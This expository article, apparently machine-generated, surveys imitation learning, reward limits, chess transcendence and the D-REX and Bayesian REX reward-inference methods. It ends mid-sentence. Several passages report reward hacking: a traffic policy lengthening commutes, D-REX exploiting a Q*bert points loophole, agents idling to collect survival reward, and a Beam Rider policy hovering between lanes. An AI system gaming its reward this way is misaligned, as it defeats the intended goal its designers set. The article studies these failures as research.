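# How far a learned policy can exceed its human demonstrators, and the methods that limit the departure

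## Imitation, reward and distance from the demonstrator

Imitation learning trains a machine learning system to do a task from records of someone doing it. The records may contain a driver's steering, a doctor's prescriptions, chess players' moves or the motions of a person guiding a robot arm by remote control. Engineers use it where a task is easier to show than to specify. Most people can pick up a cup in front of a robot, but few could write a formula that scores every possible way to do it. In reinforcement learning, the designers supply a numerical score of this kind, called a reward, and training shifts the system towards behaviour that scores higher.

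Many systems first learn to imitate people and then train on a reward to do better. The further such a system moves from what people did, the less its designers can learn from the human record about whether it is safe.

### Cloning and the average demonstrator

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At a particular junction, a driving policy might give 80% to braking, 19% to coasting and 1% to accelerating. A demonstration is a step-by-step record of the situations somebody met and the actions they took. The demonstrators also had a policy, though nobody wrote it down. It is called the demonstrator policy or behaviour policy, and often the "expert policy", even though it need not be a good one. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, let the expert be any policy at all.

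The simplest way to copy a demonstrator is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to give the demonstrator's recorded action in each situation as high a probability as it can. Liu concludes in the course notes *Imitation Learning* that a clone matches the distribution of behaviour in the data and so cannot reliably improve on the demonstrator. If nine drivers in ten brake late at the junction and one brakes early, a perfect clone brakes late nine times in ten. Its performance is near the average of the people in the data, weighted by how much each contributed, because the training objective does not mark the early braker as the one worth copying. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, likewise write that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. The exceptions they list are methods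 with an extra mechanism for correcting poor demonstrations.

A clone can also average in a cruder way. If training penalises the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action, the best prediction is the mean of the recorded actions. If half the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the clone drives straight into it. Liu points out that a bigger network does not fix this. The policy needs an output that can represent two separate good choices.

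### Why small copying errors grow

A policy's actions affect which situations it meets next, whereas a wrong prediction in ordinary supervised learning has no effect on the next input. If a policy cloned from careful drivers drifts slightly towards the kerb, it has little data on what to do because those drivers were seldom there. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

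*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the loss grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each step in states the demonstrations cover, and never recovers from its first error. In an H-step task, the first error falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils that step and every later one, H − t + 1 steps in all. Summing over t gives an expected loss of roughly εH²/2 steps when εH is small. If ε is 0.001, the clone loses about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 18.8 in a 200-step task. If each error spoiled only its own step, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

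One remedy is to let the clone act, record the situations it reaches, and ask the demonstrator what to do in them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this into an algorithm called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The performance gap between the clone and the demonstrator then grows in proportion to the length of the task, if the demonstrator could recover from a wrong action within a few steps.

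Whether the learner's shortfall must grow with the square of the task's length without such help depends on the assumptions. The 2020 analysis proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in general, even one that can query the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues show that cloning alone, trained with a logarithmic loss, achieves linear growth when the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner uses one rule for all time steps. If the learner must learn a separate rule for every step, the growth is quadratic again.

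Those results suit tasks with discrete actions, such as chess moves or words. For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can be much worse, growing exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that would settle down if left alone. Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations it is given, where copying the expert for one system destabilises the other. In their simulation of a hard case, random inputs ended with smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The theorem covers every method that learns smooth, simple policies from recorded data alone, including offline reinforcement learning. Widely spread demonstrations avoid the problem, and policies that commit to several actions at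 a time can also avoid it.

### Adding a reward

Systems are nearly always trained to maximise a proxy reward, which only partly captures the intended reward, meaning what the designers want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate many human drivers. The intended reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. A base policy is a learned or modelled imitation of the demonstrator, used as the reference for measuring how far a new policy has moved. Here it is a standard model of human driving. When reinforcement learning optimises average speed alone, the correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as the case where a proxy correlates with the intended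 reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy makes the intended reward lower than it was under that policy.

Even with a perfect reward, a second difficulty remains because actions have delayed effects. In chess, taking a queen scores well now but may lose the game ten moves later. Reinforcement learning therefore often uses Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation and following a given policy afterwards.

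The recorded data constrain the Q-value estimates for the actions they contain. Estimates for other actions are extrapolations, some of them far too high, and a policy that seeks the highest Q-value will choose those overrated actions. A system that can experiment tries them, receives less reward than predicted and corrects its estimates. Offline reinforcement learning can't make this correction because it trains only on recorded actions and rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reproduces an experiment in which performance first rises during training and then collapses, and more data does not generally prevent the collapse.

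### Three senses of exceeding people

A policy exceeds its demonstrators in the weakest sense when it beats their average. It can do this by repeating the better runs in the data and dropping the worse ones, without taking any new actions.

A model can sometimes outperform its best demonstrator without being trained on a reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only to imitate chess games and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in its data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use simulated experts with different knowledge to distinguish three ways this can happen. The experts' individual mistakes may cancel out (skill denoising), the model may follow whichever expert is strong on the question at hand (skill selection), or it may combine knowledge that no single expert had in full (skill generalization).

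A policy can do something no demonstrator did without doing it well, as the car that drives straight at the obstacle shows. How new a behaviour looks also depends on how much detail the description includes. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and now makes one with onions and carrots. The soup is new, although the robot has done every step before. They also note that a policy cannot do better than the recorded behaviour without acting differently from it somewhere, so improvement requires some novelty, at least in the sequence of actions. A policy's score alone does not show how much novelty there was, and the records contain no direct evidence about where a new action leads.

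### Limits on departure, and a one-in-a-million disaster

Suppose that in some situation the demonstrator takes a disastrous action with probability one in a million. How likely a new policy is allowed to make that action depends heavily on how the designers limit its departure from the demonstrator.

The support is the set of actions to which the demonstrator gives more than zero probability. A support limit confines the new policy to that set but lets it give those actions any probabilities. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) introduced a widely used approximation of this limit for offline reinforcement learning. Under a support limit, the new policy may always take an action that the demonstrator would take only once in a million times. Levine and colleagues describe a stricter version, which penalises the total probability that the new policy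 gives to actions whose demonstrator probability is below some threshold. If the threshold is one in a thousand and the penalised total is held at zero, this version rules out harmful actions rarer than the threshold, but it also rules out equally rare good ones.

The density ratio is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the demonstrator's probability of it. (In practice the base policy usually stands in for the demonstrator.) A cap of 10 on the ratio allows the disaster a probability of at most

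10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. The bound extends to any harm, whether or not anybody thought to list it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the identity behind this: the new policy's expected harm equals the demonstrator's expected harm with each action weighted by its density ratio. If no weight exceeds 10, expected harm can rise at most tenfold. Sampling from the top tenth of demonstrated behaviour, as a quantilizer does, imposes exactly such a cap.

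KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Developers of language models commonly use it as a penalty. Let p be the demonstrator's probability of the disaster and α the new policy's. The cheapest way to reach α, in KL terms, is to scale all the other actions down in proportion, which costs

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

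If p is one in a million and α is 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000) = 0.095 × 11.46 ≈ 1.09 and the second is about 0.905 × ln(0.905) ≈ −0.09, for a sum of 1.00. A limit of one nat therefore allows a disaster in about 9.5% of decisions, about 95,000 times the demonstrator's rate.

KL divergence can stay small even when the probability ratio is large because it averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's decisions. Raising the ratio from 10 to 95,000 raises its logarithm only from 2.3 to 11.5, and the larger value applies to fewer than a tenth of those decisions. A cap on the ratio does limit KL divergence, as Prinster and colleagues note; a cap of 10 limits it to ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But a limit on KL divergence does not cap the ratio in the same way, and holding the disaster to one in 100,000 by KL alone would require a budget of about 0.000014 nats, which leaves almost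 no room to differ from the demonstrator in anything.

KL limits work better against extremely rare events. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for strings of text that a reward model overrates. The best one they found had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the language model Llama 2-chat, and a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model.

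All of these limits treat a rare disastrous action the same as an equally rare skillful one. If the demonstrator chooses an excellent action once in a thousand times, a support limit lets the new policy choose it always, a KL limit of one nat lets it do so about 22% of the time, and a ratio cap of 10 lets it do so 1% of the time. Levine and colleagues raise this objection to KL limits using the example of a demonstrator who acts at random. The data cover every action, so learning should be easy, but the limit still forces the new policy to stay partly random.

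### Limits over a whole episode

All the figures so far concern a single decision. Most tasks are episodes of many steps, and there a ratio limit on each step multiplies. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. The responses follow the same probabilities under both policies and cancel, so the density ratio of the episode is the product of the ratios at its steps. A cap of 1.2 looks strict. Over 50 steps it allows

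1.2^50 ≈ 9,100.

A disaster that happens to the demonstrator in one episode in a million may then happen to the new policy in almost one in a hundred. Suppose the disaster requires 50 small lapses in a row, none of them reckless on its own. If the demonstrator commits each lapse with probability 0.759, the full chain occurs about once in a million episodes. A policy that commits each with probability 0.91 completes the chain in about 0.9% of episodes. By 76 steps the permitted ratio passes a million, so the cap no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-million accident. To keep the ratio for the whole 50-step episode within 10, the designers would need a cap of about 1.047 per step.

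Probability ratios multiply over the steps of an episode, but KL divergences add, so 0.02 nats at each of 50 steps totals one nat. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million episode to 9.5%.

### Trust in the reward and the choice of limit

The right kind of limit, and how tight it should be, depend on how far the designers can trust the reward. If the reward correctly scores everything a demonstrator might do, as the result of a chess game does, a support limit is enough, because it keeps the Q-values near data and the reward steers the policy away from rare blunders. If the reward may miss a rare harm or even score it highly, a support limit gives no protection and a KL budget gives little. A ratio cap holds however wrong the reward is, but it gives up most of the benefit of rare good actions. Laidlaw and colleagues make the dependence on the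 reward exact for another measure, the chi-squared divergence, which averages the density ratio where KL averages its logarithm. A chi-squared budget of 1 would allow the one-in-a-million disaster about 0.1% of the time. They find that the penalty can be weaker the better the proxy correlates with the intended reward under the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their work, sets the penalty's strength at the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. This factor falls slowly, to 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.9. The size of the reward's worst errors matters as well as the average error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the intended reward and extreme ones are sufficiently rare, loosening a KL penalty keeps raising the intended reward. If extreme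 errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero while doing no better than the base policy on the intended reward.

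## Chess: a model that outplays the players it imitates

Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, only to predict the next symbol in records of human chess games. Two of the three achieved what they call transcendence, meaning that the model's average score is higher than that of its best demonstrator.

### Rating caps and results

The games came from Lichess, a free online chess server, which rates players with a system called Glicko-2. The average player has a rating of about 1500, and a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95% of the points between them. From about a billion games played in 2023, Zhang and colleagues made three training sets, which left out players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500. They named the resulting models ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500. (Monroe,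 Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe a different system with the same name. They note that methods for playing strong chess and methods for predicting human play have diverged. The earlier ChessFormer learned only prediction, and its makers then tested it for strength.)

Each model has 50 million parameters and receives a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It never receives the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, Zhang's team had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, whose ratings the team had estimated at 1552, 1842 and 2142. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

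The models' strength depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest predictions. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. The tests ran from 0.001, where it nearly always plays its likeliest move, to 1.5, where its play is more erratic than that of the people it imitates. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though another passage of the paper puts ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1450. ChessFormer 1000 was therefore rated 450 to 500 points above the best players in its training data, and ChessFormer 1300 about 200 points above the best in its own. Both exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 never exceeded its cap and played at about the level of the players in its data.

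### Low temperature as a vote

Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives to move a. Sampling at temperature τ replaces it with

q(a)^(1/τ) / Σ q(b)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the moves b. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ falls towards 0 the exponent grows, the gaps between the probabilities widen, and the likeliest move takes nearly all the probability. (The paper's formal definition has exp(q(a)/τ) in place of q(a)^(1/τ). That version does not return the original probabilities at τ = 1, but it has the same limit as τ approaches 0, which is all the theorems need.)

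Suppose that players find the best move in some position 40% of the time and spread their errors over five other moves, at 12% each. A perfect clone at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. A clone that always plays the most likely move finds it every time, even though most players don't. If the players' errors instead all fall on one tempting blunder, played 60% of the time, the clone at temperature 1 is still right 40% of the time, but the clone that always plays the most likely move blunders every time.

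| Temperature | Chance of the best move, errors spread over five moves | Chance of the best move, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 16% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The procedure works like a vote because the model's prediction is an average over the players. Each player splits one vote among the possible moves, according to how often they would play each one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a beginner who plays in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players and always makes the move that most of them shout. Each of those players will blunder once or twice in a game, but seldom at the same moment as most of the others.

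In the first example, the vote multiplies the probability of the most likely move by 2.5 (its density ratio) and makes every other move less likely. A blunder that one player in a million would make practically disappears, as does a brilliant move that only one in a thousand would find.

ChessFormer's vote is approximate, because the model writes each move one character at a time and the first character usually names the piece. Suppose 40% of players would make the same queen move and 45% would move a knight, split evenly among three moves. At a temperature near zero, the model writes "N" for knight and then has to complete a move that only 15% of players would choose.

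### The condition for beating the best player

Zhang and colleagues treat each position as a separate question with a reward for each answer, and assume that every player answers every question equally often. At temperature 1, the clone's expected reward is then the plain average of the players' rewards, so the clone can beat the best player only at a lower temperature. Their central result is that a low enough temperature achieves this if and only if always playing the clone's most likely move earns more than the best player does.

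The paper proves that two simple kinds of data meet this condition. One comes from a single player who knows the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. If there are 30 legal moves and the player picks at random 90% of the time, the player makes the best move 13% of the time (10% deliberately and 3% by chance) and each of the other moves 3% of the time. The best move is still the most likely one, so even one demonstrator can be enough if the errors are random.

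The other kind comes from several specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in some positions and at random elsewhere. If ten specialists each master a different tenth of the positions, the best move again gets 13% of the votes and every other move gets 3%. Choosing the move with the most votes therefore gives the best move every time, while each specialist alone finds it 13% of the time on average.

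After about move 15 in real chess games, nearly every position in the data is unique, so a position rarely has moves from several players to count. Something like a vote can happen only if the network treats similar positions alike. Zhang's team found that ChessFormer's internal representations reflected which side was winning, which the paper offers as evidence that the model does generalise in this way.

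### Where the extra strength comes from

To see which moves improved, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. At each turn they drew 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the probability of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised the estimate from 37.8% to just under 40% on average. A small number of positions had relatively large gains, some above five percentage points. This fits the tendency of weak players to make reasonable moves for most of the game and then lose by blundering at a critical point. In one of the paper's examples, Black has a pinned rook and only one move avoids a heavy loss. As the temperature falls, the model converges on that move.

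Even so, the vote was often wrong. ChessFormer 1000 played Stockfish's first choice 22.6% of the time at temperature 1, 25.1% at 0.75 and 29.6% at 0.001. A second or third choice can be nearly as good as the first, but at the lowest temperature a third of the model's moves were outside Stockfish's top five.

### Why ChessFormer 1500 failed

The paper attributes this to a lack of diversity. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, a vote has fewer random errors to remove at the 1500 level.

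To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues measured how much players disagree in the same position. They divided the entropy of the players' choices by its largest possible value, which gives 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average was highest in the 1000-capped data and lowest in the 1500-capped data, as the explanation predicts. They could measure disagreement only in the roughly 3,000 positions per data set that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, which excludes most of the middlegame.

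The three data sets differ in both strength and diversity, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Entropy also includes disagreement between equally good moves, which voting cannot improve. All three models finished near 1500, as we would expect if that were the highest rating a network of this size could reach without seeing the board.

Results from Maia, an older family of models, also suggest that diversity is an incomplete explanation. Each Maia imitates Lichess players within a narrow rating band. Zhang and colleagues report that the version for players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500, and credit it as the main inspiration for their work. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, every Maia plays above the band it imitates, and the bands go up to 1900. Players well above 1500 apparently still make enough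 scattered mistakes for averaging to help.

### Selecting and combining skills

Abreu and colleagues classify this kind of vote as one of three routes to transcendence. To test all three, they built a network of about 25,000 fictional entities linked by 54,500 facts, such as where somebody died. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about the entities, and language models learned to imitate the paragraphs. Since the names were invented, the models could not have learned any of the answers beforehand.

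Skill denoising works as a vote among experts. It requires several experts who write about the same things and whose errors are independent. In the experiment, 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right, yet a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. The correct answer can win with a fifth of the votes because the experts who know it agree, while the rest are split among many false answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

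Skill selection can work even where most people share a misconception, provided that people write more about what they know. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence requires the more accurate expert on a question to be, on average, the one who contributes more of the text about it. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, and who each write 80% of the text on their own field. A clone at temperature 1 is right

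0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

of the time in both fields. On a test divided equally between the fields, each expert scores 60%. The clone needs no low temperature here, because the better expert already has more of the votes. (The earlier chess theory excluded this route by assuming that all players answer every question equally often.) Something similar may happen in chess if players who know an opening well tend to steer for it.

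In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, which were grouped by topic. A parameter α set how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who was right about a fraction s of a topic would include a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). Accuracy rose with α and became nearly perfect with enough experts. But the experiment used only values of α from 0.8 to 1, and even at 0.8 an expert was five times as likely to include a fact from a topic they had fully mastered as from one they knew nothing about. People who write on the internet may keep less strictly to what they know.

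Abreu and colleagues tested skill generalisation with two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a given work received, where one expert knows who the screenwriter is and another knows the award. Their model had learned nearly all the single facts and had seen 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both steps. It scored 34% on questions that required combining different experts' knowledge, against 20% for guessing from simple statistics. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate answer raised it to over 60%, but Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into skill selection, since some expert knows each step.

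Generalisation requires many examples of facts being combined. The paper argues that a learner biased toward simple rules will learn to combine facts once that takes less storage than memorising every two-step answer. The 80,000 examples outnumber the 54,500 single facts, so this condition seems to hold here unless combining facts takes a large fixed amount of storage. The model still got only about a third of the crossing questions right, so its bias toward the simpler rule was probably weaker than the paper assumes.

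### Errors that people share

Human chess mistakes are partly random and partly shared. Maia Chess' *introducing maia* reports that the version of Maia trained on 1100-rated players predicts their exact moves more than half the time. No version of the engines Stockfish and Leela did better than 46% at any human level tested. If weak players' errors were only random noise around the best move, a model of weak players should predict their moves little better than an engine that looks for the best move. The difference suggests that weak players have some bad preferences in common. In the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*, Ashton Anderson, one of Maia's creators, also describes mistakes that an individual player makes so regularly that a model can predict the next one. Lichess compares playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, which averages out individual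 mistakes but still makes many human-like blunders.

Models trained by imitation alone have therefore exceeded their demonstrators by removing scattered errors and by combining different people's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not, and Abreu and colleagues leave what they call skill discovery out of their taxonomy.

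Imitation also cannot detect an error that most people share. If 60% of players choose one move in a position and 40% choose another, the clone learns those probabilities whether the popular move is the best one or a blunder. Lowering the temperature makes the clone play the popular move more often, which helps in the first case and hurts in the second. More games by the same players would only make the estimate of 60% more precise. To tell the cases apart, a learner needs information about which move works better, such as a reward, the results of the games or a goal inferred from the demonstrations. ChessFormer's training data did include the results, but each result came after all the moves the model had to predict in that game.

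## Atari games and control tasks: inferring the goal behind demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, and a system can then train on that reward. The system may outperform its demonstrators, because someone who does a task badly can still show what they are trying to do. If a player keeps moving the paddle towards the ball but often misses, a learner can infer that the goal is to hit the ball and then practise until it misses less often.

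### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with anything a demonstrator does. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives a less trivial example, in which a demonstrator always takes the best of three actions. Of the other two, one is mediocre and one is terrible. A reward of 1 for the best action and 0 for the others explains the demonstrator's choice perfectly, but if the best action later stops working, the learner has no reason to prefer the mediocre action to the terrible one.

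A ranking of all three actions would remove this ambiguity. Brown and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison of two runs eliminates half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons eliminate about 99% of them. But people find ranking tedious and make mistakes, and many collections of demonstrations are unranked. Brown and colleagues' method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), generates its own rankings.

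### How D-REX works

D-REX begins with behavioural cloning. Brown's team used ten demonstrations for each of seven Atari games and one 1,000-step demonstration for each of two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah.

It then deliberately makes the clone worse by swapping its chosen action for a random one with probability ε. For Atari, the team set ε to 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and recorded 20 games at each level. If the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many possible actions, the noisy clone picks it with probability about β(1 − ε). A clone that picks the best action 60% of the time without noise would pick it about 45% of the time at ε = 25% and 15% at ε = 75%.

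D-REX ranks every run with less noise above every run with more, so nobody has to watch the runs or score them.

Next, a neural network learns a reward that agrees with the ranking. It gives a number to each moment of play, with the game's score masked out of the picture, and the sum of these numbers is the run's total, R. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability

exp(R_better) / (exp(R_better) + exp(R_worse))

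for pairs of excerpts from the runs. If the better excerpt has a total of 5 and the worse one a total of 3, this probability is 88%.

Finally, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a new policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames of an Atari game or a million steps of a robot simulation.

The reward is low for whatever becomes more common as the noise increases and high for whatever becomes rarer. Things equally common at all noise levels have little effect. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the network gave its lowest reward to the frame just before a shark hit the submarine. A policy that avoids sharks better than the clone does will therefore receive more reward than the clone, even though no demonstration was that good. In its last step, D-REX tries out new behaviour with no penalty for departing from the demonstrator, whereas voting among chess players could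 only select from moves they already made.

### When the theorem guarantees improvement

Brown and colleagues prove that the new policy beats the demonstrations' average, measured by the true reward, if

J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

J(π\*) is the total reward of the best possible policy and J(D) is the average total of the demonstrations, so the left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, ‖ε‖∞ is the learned reward's largest error in any situation (this ε is unrelated to the noise level). The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up this error over the whole future. The theorem describes each situation by a list of numerical features and treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of them. ε_Φ is the largest difference between the new policy and the best possible one in the discounted total of any feature.

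The proof shows that the right side is an upper limit on the new policy's shortfall. If that limit is below the demonstrator's shortfall, the new policy must be better than the demonstrator.

Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, which makes its total 100. If the demonstrator's total is 60, the shortfall is 40. A learned reward that is never wrong by more than 0.1 uses up

2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 20

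of this, and the guarantee holds as long as ε_Φ is below 20. If the error reaches 0.2 in even one situation, the guarantee is gone, although the policy may still turn out better. For a demonstrator whose total is 95, the largest error would have to stay below 0.025.

The theorem's guarantee is therefore strongest when the demonstrator is poor. It also depends on the learned reward being nearly right everywhere, including in situations no demonstration reached, and nobody can check this without knowing the true reward.

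### Scores against the best demonstration

The demonstrators in these experiments were reinforcement learning agents that Brown and colleagues trained on the true score and stopped well before they reached their best, which is the kind of demonstrator the theorem favours. The learner never received the true score. The table compares D-REX with the demonstrations and, for Atari, with a policy that earned a reward of 1 for every step it survived.

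| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Reward for survival only | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 68.9 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 624 | 1,122.5 |
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | not tested | 2,072 |
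| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | not tested | 973 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, though each of its scores is from the best of three training runs. In every Atari game except Pong, its worst playthrough also scored higher than the demonstrator's worst.

Some of the improvement had little to do with inferring the demonstrator's goal. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, a reward for survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration, because players who live longer in these games usually score more. In Q\*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This was its greatest success by game score, but probably a failure for anyone who wanted a policy that plays the game normally.

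The learned reward function also often gave a small reward for merely staying alive, and some policies stayed at the start screen collecting it instead of playing. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below everything else. They admit that this puts some human knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky tasks.

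### Bayesian REX and the do-nothing policy

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, published a year later, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to detect such loopholes. Their method, Bayesian REX, samples many thousands of reward functions that fit a given ranking of demonstrations reasonably well. In the Atari experiments, they ranked 12 demonstrations by their true scores. Designers can then evaluate any policy under all the sampled rewards, using its average predicted return and the 5th percentile, a pessimistic estimate that the predicted returns exceed under 95% of the sampled rewards.

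The team tested these estimates on a policy that did nothing. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, a player can do nothing for almost 100,000 steps before the simulator stops the game. The table compares this policy with a partly trained agent that played the game and, for Breakout, also with a policy trained on the most likely of the sampled rewards.

| Game and policy | True score | Average estimate | 5th percentile |
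|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, do nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, do nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, trained on the likeliest reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Seaquest, partly trained agent | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, do nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

In all three games, the average estimate rated doing nothing above the agent that played. The pessimistic estimate showed the mistake clearly in Beam Rider, where some sampled reward functions scored such a long, empty game high and others scored it very low. It failed in Seaquest, because nearly all the sampled reward functions gave credit for survival. Adding one ranked recording of a player doing nothing corrected both Seaquest estimates, which fell to −321.7 and −578.2. This correction takes little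 effort, but someone must first think of the bad policy and record it.

Breakout had the opposite problem, because the policy with the worst pessimistic estimate was by far the best player. The best demonstration had scored only 32 points and no demonstrator had reached the upper rows of bricks, so the rankings did not rule out the possibility that hitting those bricks was bad. The low estimate showed that the policy was doing something new, but not whether that was good. When the team added one recording of this policy, ranked best, and one of the do-nothing policy, ranked worst, the pessimistic estimate for the good player rose to 289.1.

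An earlier version of Bayesian REX had also produced a policy that hacked its learned reward (it raised the proxy without achieving the intended goal). In Beam Rider, enemies fire along fixed lanes. The policy pressed left and right in quick alternation to keep its ship between two of the lanes, where it survived for a very long time and scored almost nothing. The team later gave the finished version of Bayesian REX 2,000 steps of this policy to judge, along with 2,000 steps from each of two others:

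| Beam Rider policy | True score | Average estimate | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 2,135 | 36.7 | 19.5 |
| Trained on Bayesian REX's reward | 649 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| Hovering between lanes | 2 | 28.8 | 10.2 |

Both estimates rank the hovering policy last, which is encouraging, but they also rank the policy trained on the learned reward well above one that scored three times as many points. A policy trained to maximise a learned reward tends to exploit whatever that reward overvalues, so the same reward is a poor measure of the policy's performance, even at the 5th percentile.

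The estimates did better with human play, which one of the researchers recorded. In Beam Rider, they correctly ranked a good game above a bad one, and both above a game in which the player moved and fired busily while trying not to hit anything. In Space Invaders, they rated a player who hid behind a barrier and never fired above one who shot only two columns of aliens and scored 315 points. The player who hid had survived longer. When the team compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the estimates reversed the order of these two players, but still put the one who shot two columns below one who fired rapidly without dodging and scored only 210 points. Brown and colleagues stress that the pessimistic estimate is only as reliable as the features the network has learned and the rankings it receives.

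### Matching every demonstration on every cost

D-REX assumes that noise makes the clone worse. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, point out that this assumption can fail if most of the demonstrations are extremely poor. Their own method needs no ranking. The designers list the quantities to keep low in a task, such as time and jerkiness, without saying how much each one matters.

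The aim is a policy whose cost is no higher than the demonstrator's on any item in the list. If no weight is negative, the policy's weighted total cannot be higher either, so it is at least as good overall however the demonstrator weighs the costs. This holds even if every demonstrator has different priorities.

A single policy can seldom achieve this against every demonstration, so Ziebart's team minimises a quantity called subdominance, which measures how far the policy is from achieving it. For one cost, the subdominance is

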